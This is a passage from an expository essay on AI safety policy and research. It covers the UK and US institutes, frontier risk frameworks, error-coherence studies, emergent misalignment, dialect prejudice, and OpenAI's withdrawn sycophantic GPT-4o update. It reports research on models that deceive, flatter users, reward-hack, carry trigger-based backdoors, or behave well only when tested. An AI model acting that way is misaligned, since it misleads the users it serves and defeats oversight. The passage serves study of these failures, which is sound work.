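The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for the institute's early tests:

- "Dual-use" capabilities, which could also help criminals with cyberattacks, disinformation or weapons.
- Societal impacts, among them "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination".
- The strength of a system's safeguards against people trying to break them.
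- Loss of control, for example through a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

The second area is largely AI ethics, the third is close to robustness, and the fourth is where alignment matters most. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* used the analysis of training data for bias as its example of a technical tool the institute might provide. But the institute was meant to study only the most advanced AI, so a court risk score like COMPAS would have been outside its scope even if it was unfair.

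On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Its priorities were now chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

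Ministers also maintained that little had changed. Kyle said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change", and according to a statement on the UK Parliament website, the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". These claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 list, but they could still fairly describe what the staff had been doing, since a plan to test for discrimination does not show that anyone did. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, noted that the government had previously committed to tackling these risks through its own institute, and said it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them.

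Kyle (2025) gave a partial answer ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He said his department would deal with bias through other programmes, including a competition that supports ways of reducing it. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. So alignment remained part of the institute's work under its new name, and in July 2025 the institute announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. Bias was the only topic on the 2023 list that ministers had expressly excluded.

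The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised a different concern, about the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that advanced models can themselves endanger national security because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

### The American institute and its successor

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An executive order by President Biden set its tasks. Wang (2024) observes in *Contesting AI Safety* that "safety" in the order seemed to cover everything from civil rights to biological weapons.

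The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee wanted the institute to keep that breadth. Its members included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jon Kleinberg, whose 2016 proof showed why risk scores cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. The committee's *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) argued that AI safety includes "known harms to people such as bias and discrimination" along with potential catastrophes. One of its examples was a self-driving car that fails to recognize people with darker skin as pedestrians, which is both a fairness problem and a safety problem. The committee also cited the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907 and the Chernobyl disaster as failures of organizations as well as of engineering.

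The institute did not have to follow this advice. The committee called the evidence for catastrophic risks "largely speculative" for now and said alignment was difficult to measure, but it also cited a survey in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI looked only at what a system could do, not at how people used it or how it affected society.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

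Lutnick's announcement mentions neither bias, which the British announcement explicitly excluded, nor loss of control. Its closest reference to loss of control is an instruction to look for backdoors and "covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries. The words "such as" left CAISI some room to consider other risks, but "demonstrable" is an awkward test for a danger that people hope to prevent before anyone demonstrates it.

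These changes count against the distraction argument's claim about politicians. Both governments dropped bias as a concern after the talk of extinction had died down, and the American one also dropped "safety" and loss of control. Lutnick explained the American change by saying that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". Supporters of the argument could reply that an institute built around frontier models was always likely to treat bias as expendable, and the British case gives them some support.

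### "Woke AI" and the federal order

Lutnick's mention of censorship came from a dispute over chatbots and image generators. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* traces that dispute to the "guardrails" that companies put on their products after ChatGPT. Models trained on the internet reproduced its prejudices, and retraining them would have been slow and expensive, so companies added cheaper corrections. A developer might adjust an image generator so that it did not show every professional as white. If the adjustment was too strong, it might show the American founding fathers as Black.

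An alignment researcher would call this a badly specified objective, because the developers wanted variety in pictures of doctors but not of George Washington. Many people on the American right took the incident as proof that the companies were "woke". Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as removing such guardrails, arguing that AI "should not be taught to lie". By 2024, a politician who promised "safe AI" could mean preventing extinction, reducing discrimination or undoing the measures against discrimination.

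President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on 23 July 2025. The order (Federal Register, 2025) treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI. Its definition of that phrase includes discrimination by race or sex, but also the concepts of unconscious bias, systemic racism and intersectionality. Intersectionality is the idea that led Buolamwini and Gebru to report errors for darker-skinned women separately.

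The order applies only to large language models that federal agencies buy. They must follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking. A model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

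Agencies must write these principles into their contracts. If a vendor breaks them and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the system.

The order requires less than its title suggests. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing how it shapes the model's judgments, for example through the standing instructions it gives the model, and agencies should avoid asking for the model's weights. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary card for the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the memo expires after two years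 unless the budget office extends it. Mitchell, Gebru, Raji and others proposed the model card in 2018 to expose unequal error rates.

An agency that wants more evidence can ask for the results of bias tests, such as Vought's example of paired prompts on political topics. A tester could ask a model for a joke about a Democratic senator, then for the same joke about a Republican, and compare the answers. This is like the résumé name swap, but it changes party instead of sex. But the memo does not require an agency buying a résumé screener to ask how often it rejects qualified women, though discrimination law still applies to the agency's hiring.

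### One harm in three classifications

Official lists of AI risks differ partly because they use different criteria. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by cause: "malicious use", where someone intends harm; "malfunctions", where the system fails without anyone intending it; and "systemic risks", which come from wide adoption. The European Union's AI Act classifies applications mainly by how people use them and how that use could affect health, safety and fundamental rights, and it has separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. A company's frontier safety framework, which sets out when the company will restrict a new model, groups risks by what the model can do.

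| Harm | International AI Safety Report 2026 | EU AI Act | Most companies' frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A résumé screener rejects qualified women | Outside its scope (a malfunction in the 2025 edition) | High-risk use that threatens fundamental rights | No trigger |
| The screener misstates what a résumé contains | Malfunction | Accuracy requirement for a high-risk use | No trigger |
| A chatbot helps someone make a chemical weapon | Malicious use | Systemic risk | Trigger |
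| An AI agent escapes its operators' control | Malfunction | Systemic risk | Trigger |
| AI puts many office workers out of a job | Systemic risk | No category of its own | No trigger |

The report and the Act use "systemic risk" differently. In the report it means effects on society such as lost jobs or weakened human autonomy. In the Act it means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The Act's definition mentions fundamental rights, so a very large model that spread discrimination widely could pose a systemic risk. However, the accompanying code of practice names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It treats discrimination only as something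 to consider when they look for other systemic risks.

Frontier safety frameworks consist of "if–then" commitments. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model crosses the threshold, it needs stronger safeguards before release. Silva (2026) reports in *Whose Safety?* that the frameworks converge on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for discrimination. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, adds harmful manipulation. Neither has a threshold for discrimination.

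Silva notes two exceptions. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory outcomes. This makes sense because its customers are more likely to screen job applicants than to build weapons.

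The other companies do test for bias, and many publish a score on the BBQ benchmark. But a worrying score doesn't commit a company to any action, whereas a worrying result on biological weapons can delay a release under a framework.

### The case for a narrow scope

The strongest practical reason for a government institute not to study bias is that other people can, as Buolamwini and Gebru did without any company's help. Testing whether a model can help build a nerve agent requires secret knowledge, and the British institute's founders argued that only governments could run such tests. An institute with a limited number of scientists should probably have them work on what nobody outside can do.

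Kyle also gave a democratic reason in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, saying that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Chouldechova's equation strengthens this argument, perhaps more than Kyle realized, because no experiment can settle the trade-off it describes.

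Scientists can measure a system's errors without deciding which errors are fair. The British institute had already said it would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions. It could likewise have published error rates for each group and left Parliament to decide which differences were fair.

A third defence is that weapons and cyberattacks allow measurable thresholds, but discrimination does too. American regulators adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that an employer should worry if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's. The invented screener with the two-column bug recommended 76% of qualified men and 68% of qualified women, and 68/76 is about 0.89, so it would pass. The four-fifths threshold is arbitrary, but so is any line between some help with a weapon and too much. The main difficulty is that a general-purpose model has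 no selection rate until somebody uses it to select people. Its developer can only test likely uses, and an employer who changes the instructions may get a different result.

The remaining argument relies on existing law, which protects applicants less than it appears to. Discrimination was illegal long before language models, and the lawsuit against Workday shows that applicants can sue a supplier of screening software. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and applicants who never learn why they were rejected are unlikely to bring one. Screening software also usually discriminates through "disparate impact", which is when a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against it.

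### The case against it

Silva's main objection is that companies drew up their frameworks internally, without consulting the public, and those frameworks influence which tests researchers build and which research gets funding. If Silva is right, a harm that a framework leaves out also becomes harder to study, and the lack of research then makes the omission look reasonable. This is plausible, though fairness research had its own conferences and a large literature before any company had a frontier framework.

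Silva also disputes the idea that racism is a lesser kind of harm. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, *Whose Safety?* argues that Western thought treats the wealthy white man as the model of humanity, so that a threat to him counts as a catastrophe while a threat to Black people counts as bias. Critics could easily attack Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 statement that being replaced by a smarter intelligence was a more serious threat than discrimination. Kamala Harris, then vice president, made a similar point to Silva's at the British summit when she asked whether an abusive partner's threats with explicit deepfake pictures were "not existential" for the woman concerned.

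This is a good argument for counting discrimination as serious, and slavery and colonialism show how catastrophic it can be. But the argument does not show that one threshold or one institute should deal with both problems. Hinton's ranking depends on how likely extinction is, which *Whose Safety?* doesn't try to estimate. It does not depend on whose lives count, because extinction would kill Black people too.

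Wang objects to the word "safety" itself. He compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety issue, with SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed in September 2024, that was aimed at mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could pass either test and fail the other. Wang calls safety a "boundary object", something that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. That vagueness had helped Biden's order combine different concerns. It also let later officials remove part of the meaning and claim continuity, as Kyle did.

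An institute with a narrow remit is therefore easiest to defend when another body has the money and authority to test for the harms the institute leaves out. The main alternative Kyle named, a competition for new ideas, does not replace testing the models people use.

### The political camps

Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, sorted the American factions for journalists new to the subject, covering events up to December 2025. Justen works for a journalism centre that Coefficient Giving funds. That foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $530 million to work on AI risk, so the guide has a connection to one of the camps it describes:

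- AI safety now includes people worried about job losses, child safety and the concentration of power, as well as extinction. Its members disagree bitterly about Anthropic, which some see as the most careful developer and others as a hypocrite.
- Ethics and bias has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition, which Justen calls "Bluesky AI" after the social network. It objects to AI's use of energy, water and copyrighted work, and dislikes AI products more than most people in the safety camp do.
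- The Tech Right, including the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, wants faster development and little regulation.
- The MAGA base, with Steve Bannon as its best-known voice, distrusts technology companies and worries about jobs, children and religious values.

The last two camps competed for influence in Trump's White House, while the first two had no power there. On regulation, though, alliances formed across the two pairs. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a plan to punish states that regulate AI. Bannon, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren had all opposed the plan. Academics had recommended this sort of agreement, without shared reasons, to the safety and ethics camps. It came about because the camps had a common opponent, and their differences remained unsettled. In December Trump bypassed Congress with an order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

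The scope of federal safety policy shifted again in 2026, though not towards bias. In June Trump created a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order* (Williams, 2026) describes the process as covering national security risks. On 29 September the White House announced an accord with the industry and an order on "super intelligence", a subject far from the "demonstrable" risks of the year before. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

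The federal government continued to develop its policy on bias through purchasing. In August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, partly because of its "unbiased AI principles" (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause around the end of September, and some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). In October, the Pentagon sent guidance on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality to its own buyers (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

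## Experiments that fall between the fields, 2024 to 2026

Official lists of AI risks put each harm in one category. Since 2024, researchers have found several failures in language models that are harder to place, either because one field noticed the problem and another has the tools to fix it, or because two fields explain the same behaviour differently.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Rohin Shah and others had argued in 2022 that a system competently pursuing the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that merely blunders. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, most of its error is bias, and if its answers keep changing, most of it is variance:

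error = bias² + variance.

They calculated this in several ways, with similar results. The simplest version writes each answer as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. Let y be the right answer, f the model's answer on one try and f̄ the average of its answers. Then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f̄ − f‖²,

where E means the average over tries and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences. The table applies the formula to three invented models answering a question with four options, of which A is right. The last column divides variance by error, which Hägele and colleagues call "error incoherence".

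| Model | Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | A 10%, B 90% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Scattered | A 40%, B, C and D 20% each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Mostly right | A 90%, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025 and since overtaken by newer models. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, error incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate. In larger Qwen3 models, errors were more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

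Hägele and colleagues concluded that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. After criticism, they revised their public summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as "inconsistent".

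In the table, the stubborn model and the mostly right one give their most common answer equally often, yet the first scores 10% for incoherence and the second 90%. A model can therefore look more incoherent because it has learned the right answer. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, confirmed this with the original study's code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum, and a model that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. They then re-measured the data for three model families in four other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. In every family, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest. The original result may still describe the errors that remain, but it is not good evidence that larger models contradict themselves more.

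Reliability researchers have their own measure that avoids the problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, calculate the share p of successful runs, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The stubborn and mostly right models both score 0.64, and the scattered one scores 0.04. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They explicitly exclude value alignment from their study, so they can report that an agent is erratic without deciding what it is trying to do.

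The finding about length is better supported, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answer options look plausible, whichever model produces it. Data on coding agents raise a similar doubt. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed attempts by agents to edit code. What it calls coherence collapse accounted for 63.7% of failures in the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% in the shortest quarter, but some agents probably ran longer because they were already struggling. Another kind of failure, in which the agent reached nearly correct code and then spoiled it, made up about one in ten failures regardless of run length.

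### When is a consistent error a wrong goal?

The study's title refers to misalignment, but bias in its formula is only a tendency to be wrong in the same direction. In *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong writer known as RobertM objected that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a bad disposition. The formula cannot distinguish the two. A weak model may pick the same wrong answer on a chemistry test every time because it has not learned the chemistry. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would also score high on bias, but because it had learned the wrong goal.

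RobertM also argued that the method overlooks deceptive systems. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's five researchers, apologized for sloppy parts of the public summary but defended the paper, replying that a deceptive system would consistently cause an unwanted outcome and so would count as biased. That is true if the system misbehaves while someone is measuring it, but a system that behaves well because it expects a test would add nothing to either term.

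Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, much like failures of inner and outer alignment. They believe the outer part, the gap between the training objective and what people intended, was negligible in their experiments because the tasks had clear right answers. They expect it to dominate when the objective is badly specified, so they want more research on reward hacking. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the failures that worry alignment researchers most, which arise when the objective is wrong or the model hides what it is doing.

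The split is more useful for choosing a remedy. Averaging several answers divides the variance by their number and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini. Averaging four answers from the scattered model would cut its variance from 0.72 to 0.18, but its bias would stay at 0.48. Averaging cannot undo an action such as deleting a customer's database, so agents need other safeguards.

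*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a further test. An agent might do something dangerous because it forgot a warning it read hours earlier, because it never checked for danger, or because it gave the danger too little weight. Repeating the warning just before the risky step should prevent only the first kind of failure, which is a fault in reliability. Giving the agent a chance to ask for more information should reveal the second kind. Any remaining failures would reflect the agent's values. The post predicts that forgetting causes most failures in long runs, but this is a guess.

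The same ambiguity has appeared in commercial products. Fortune (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio regards the "laziness" of recent models as a form of reward hacking. Anthropic traced laziness in its own model to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. A user who received half an answer could not have known which explanation applied, and changing the training objective would not fix a programming fault.

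### Insecure code and harmful answers elsewhere

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an unexpected effect that they called "emergent misalignment". They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight selected questions about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to people, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. On a broader set of questions the trained model's rate was about 6%. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 gives rates of up to 50%.

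The experiments' controls are the most informative part. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or after training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The assistant wrote the same flawed programs in the educational version, so the flaws alone cannot have caused the effect. The difference was whether the assistant was deceiving the person it was supposed to help.

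One explanation is that the model takes on a different persona. During its original training it read text by many sorts of people, and someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways. Training on the code strengthens that persona, which then also shapes the model's answers to questions about politics or marriage. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found internal features that support this account, including one they linked to a "toxic persona", and restored normal answers by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead emphasizes that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Erosion alone does not easily explain the educational control, in which the model learned to write the same code and stayed well behaved.

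Graham and colleagues then asked whether these models have a stable character at all. A rate of 20% could come from a model with one malicious goal that it usually conceals, or from a model that changes its position at random. They wrote 175 questions that were clear and either important or easy to answer, asked each one 20 times, and had another AI model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. If a share p_k of the answers falls into position k, the spread is

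H = −Σ p_k log p_k,

and e^H is the effective number of positions. Twenty answers split evenly between two positions give H = 0.69 and e^H = 2. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question. The model trained on insecure code had a spread of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts of itself, whereas GPT-4.1, the model it was built from, gave the same account every time.

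The contradictions do not fit the idea that a model has a single, hidden villainous persona. When asked whether it had goals its developers did not intend, the insecure-code model sometimes boasted of wanting power and sometimes said it broke rules to make the world better. Graham and colleagues suspect that the model's older, harmless tendencies are still active and mix with the new ones. The confusion was clearer in another model, which earlier researchers had trained on facts matching Adolf Hitler's biography. It was as likely to bring up Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

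Some of this incoherence may come from general damage to the model's abilities. The insecure-code model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%. When Graham and colleagues added written reasoning to the training examples, the score recovered to 93%. The model also contradicted itself less, but still much more than an ordinary model, so a model can become incoherent without losing skill. The questions also favour ordinary models somewhat, since companies train them to have settled answers on many of the same subjects.

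Alignment researchers discovered emergent misalignment by asking open questions unrelated to the training task. A data-quality team could have found the security holes with a standard code scanner and prevented the problem by removing those examples. But the scanner would also have flagged the educational examples, and its results would not have shown that training on insecure code could affect advice about marriage. The remedies tried so far mostly involve changing the training data. Graham and colleagues restored consistency in two other models, trained on politically slanted economics, by mixing in an equal amount of harmless material. They ran few trials and measured contradictions, so their result does not establish that the slant had gone. Betley and colleagues had already trained a model that gave harmful answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, which an ordinary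 test would have missed.

### Dialect prejudice after human feedback

A model can also pass ordinary tests for racism and still treat people differently because of how they speak. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024), which later appeared in *Nature*, studied this with African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States. It adapted the matched guise method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speaker. Models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 read short texts that did not mention race, written in either African American English or standardized American English, and then had to describe the writer, choose a job for them or decide a court case.

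The models associated African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the defendant's own words were the only evidence, they convicted about 69% of speakers of the dialect and 62% of the others. When they had to choose between death and life in prison for a murderer, they chose death about 28% of the time for speakers of the dialect and 23% for the others. The wording alone affected the decisions, but the figures do not predict real verdicts because no court decides cases this way.

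Hofmann and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The later model described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them directly, but its associations with the dialect had not clearly improved. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF, but the result is consistent with how such training works. OpenAI's contractors compared several answers to one prompt, so they could mark down an openly racist answer. They did not compare answers to two prompts that differed only in dialect. Without that comparison, suggesting that somebody become a cook looks harmless, even if the model suggests becoming a professor to a person who said the same thing in standardized English.

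Swapping names on résumés, a common method in studies of hiring, would probably miss dialect prejudice too, because it doesn't change the résumé's language. That matters more for cover letters and recorded interviews than for lists of qualifications. A 2025 study of German dialects by Minh Duc Bui, Hofmann and others found prejudice in all the models it tested. But in that study, telling the model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it the dialect did. Companies may have trained their models to be careful about race in America without making them equally careful about speakers of German dialects.

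The method here came from linguistics and fairness research, and so did the idea of looking for prejudice that a speaker would deny. A partial remedy could come from alignment. Developers could score pairs of prompts together during training and penalize a model whenever dialect alone changes its verdict on a person:

loss = ordinary loss + γ × |v(x₁) − v(x₂)|,

where x₁ and x₂ are the same statement in two dialects, v is the model's rating of the speaker and γ sets the size of the penalty. Somebody who knows the dialect well would have to confirm that the two statements mean the same, and the penalty would cover only the dialects and decisions that the developers had thought of. An ethicist would add that no court should let a model infer guilt from a person's grammar, however evenly it does so.

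### Sycophancy and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive decisions and fuelled their anger. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which credits Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

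OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause in unusual detail. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users, among other things. For this update, it added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

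A hypothetical example shows how that can happen. Suppose a man describes a foolish business plan. The main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs make up 20% of the reward, the honest answer wins, 0.72 to 0.58. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins, 0.70 to 0.60. The result changes only because the weights do, without anyone deciding that flattery is good. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

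An alignment researcher would call this reward misspecification, since approval was used as a proxy for helpfulness. OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users before the full release, and they seemed to like it. But those trials also measured approval, through things like thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers, so they were likely to favour a model that had learned to win it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it launched the update because the users had responded well.

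Ethicists start from the person using the chatbot. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes reported "delusional spirals", in which people told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what was happening to them, and it kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting an ordinary explanation. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) cite cases, including a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, that people have linked to sycophantic chatbots and that led to lawsuits against OpenAI. Such reports cannot establish how often chatbots cause this kind of harm, but they show why a user's approval is a poor safeguard, since a person losing touch with reality may rate the conversation highly.

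Yang and colleagues also question the usual explanation that sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. Shapira and colleagues, for instance, note that sycophancy often increases at that stage. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training: after learning to predict text, after imitating good answers, after training on preferences, and in final form. The table gives their results for OLMo 3, whose scores rose most after the imitation stage.

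| Sycophantic behaviour | Text prediction | Imitation | Preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or spares the user in personal matters | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

Even here, most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Across three models and three tests, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's biggest late increase was in siding with the user's opinion, and it came after a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly each training dataset activated an internal pattern they had linked to sycophancy. The datasets that activated it most strongly all consisted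 of examples for the model to imitate.

This does not rule out users' thumbs-up ratings as a cause of flattery. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on fixed collections of preferences, not on live ratings from people who enjoy praise. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, the effect of preference training should also vary with the data. But a developer who corrects only the preference stage may be starting with a model that already flatters users. Yang and colleagues also draw the moral conclusion that companies cannot put all the blame on what their users like if most of the flattery comes from examples that developers select.

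Alignment researchers can change the reward, and people who prepare data can remove flattering examples before training starts. Neither step would have stopped the April update once OpenAI had built it. Users and a few uneasy testers noticed problems that the company's measurements had missed, but the testers had no power to delay the release. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

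## Measuring how separate the fields are, 2020 to 2026

Fixing a problem like sycophancy or dialect prejudice can take skills from more than one field, so it matters how often researchers in these fields work together. Three teams have tried to measure this by counting papers. Most of those papers came from conferences, but a good deal of alignment research is never presented at one.

### How the alignment community works

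Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton University studied the people who worry about catastrophic risk from AI as an "epistemic community", a group with its own values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, according to a summary from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre. Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical recruit as a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, starts following the forums and ends up building language models at a technology company. Members have spread through industry, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas reach far beyond the forums. Ahmed and colleagues did not examine AI ethics in the same depth, so their study cannot show which community is more closed.

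The community also depends on a few donors. In 2022 the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, paid for a wave of new projects and dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI in roughly two years from January 2024. (The foundation is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.)

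The article criticizes the community as too closed. Many of its researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues, funders and employees of AI companies may also be friends, housemates or partners. The article argues that people in such a small circle may mistake groupthink for truth, and that a few ideas can dominate. One example is the fashion for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a model's internal parts compute. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers to the subject ignored mainstream conferences and reinvented existing methods.

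The usual defence is that formal publication is too slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, considers a very long time in this field. Peer review in computer science is also unreliable, since overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do the reviewing. Researchers across machine learning therefore post preprints before peer review.

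These are good reasons to publish quickly, but they don't explain why a paper never goes to a conference later. According to Transformer, Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities tend to say that everyone they want to talk to already works with them, that they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they are too busy. Of these reasons, only being too busy has much to do with speed.

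The AI safety community is still small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimate starts from a list of known organizations, so it misses people who spend part of their time on safety elsewhere. The list has also changed between versions, which raised the estimate of technical researchers in 2016 from under 50 in the 2022 version to over 100 in the newer one. A more recent count by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff at four leading AI companies, or 3.4% of their employees. OpenAI had around 200 of them and xAI two or three.

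### Showing that a failure will not happen

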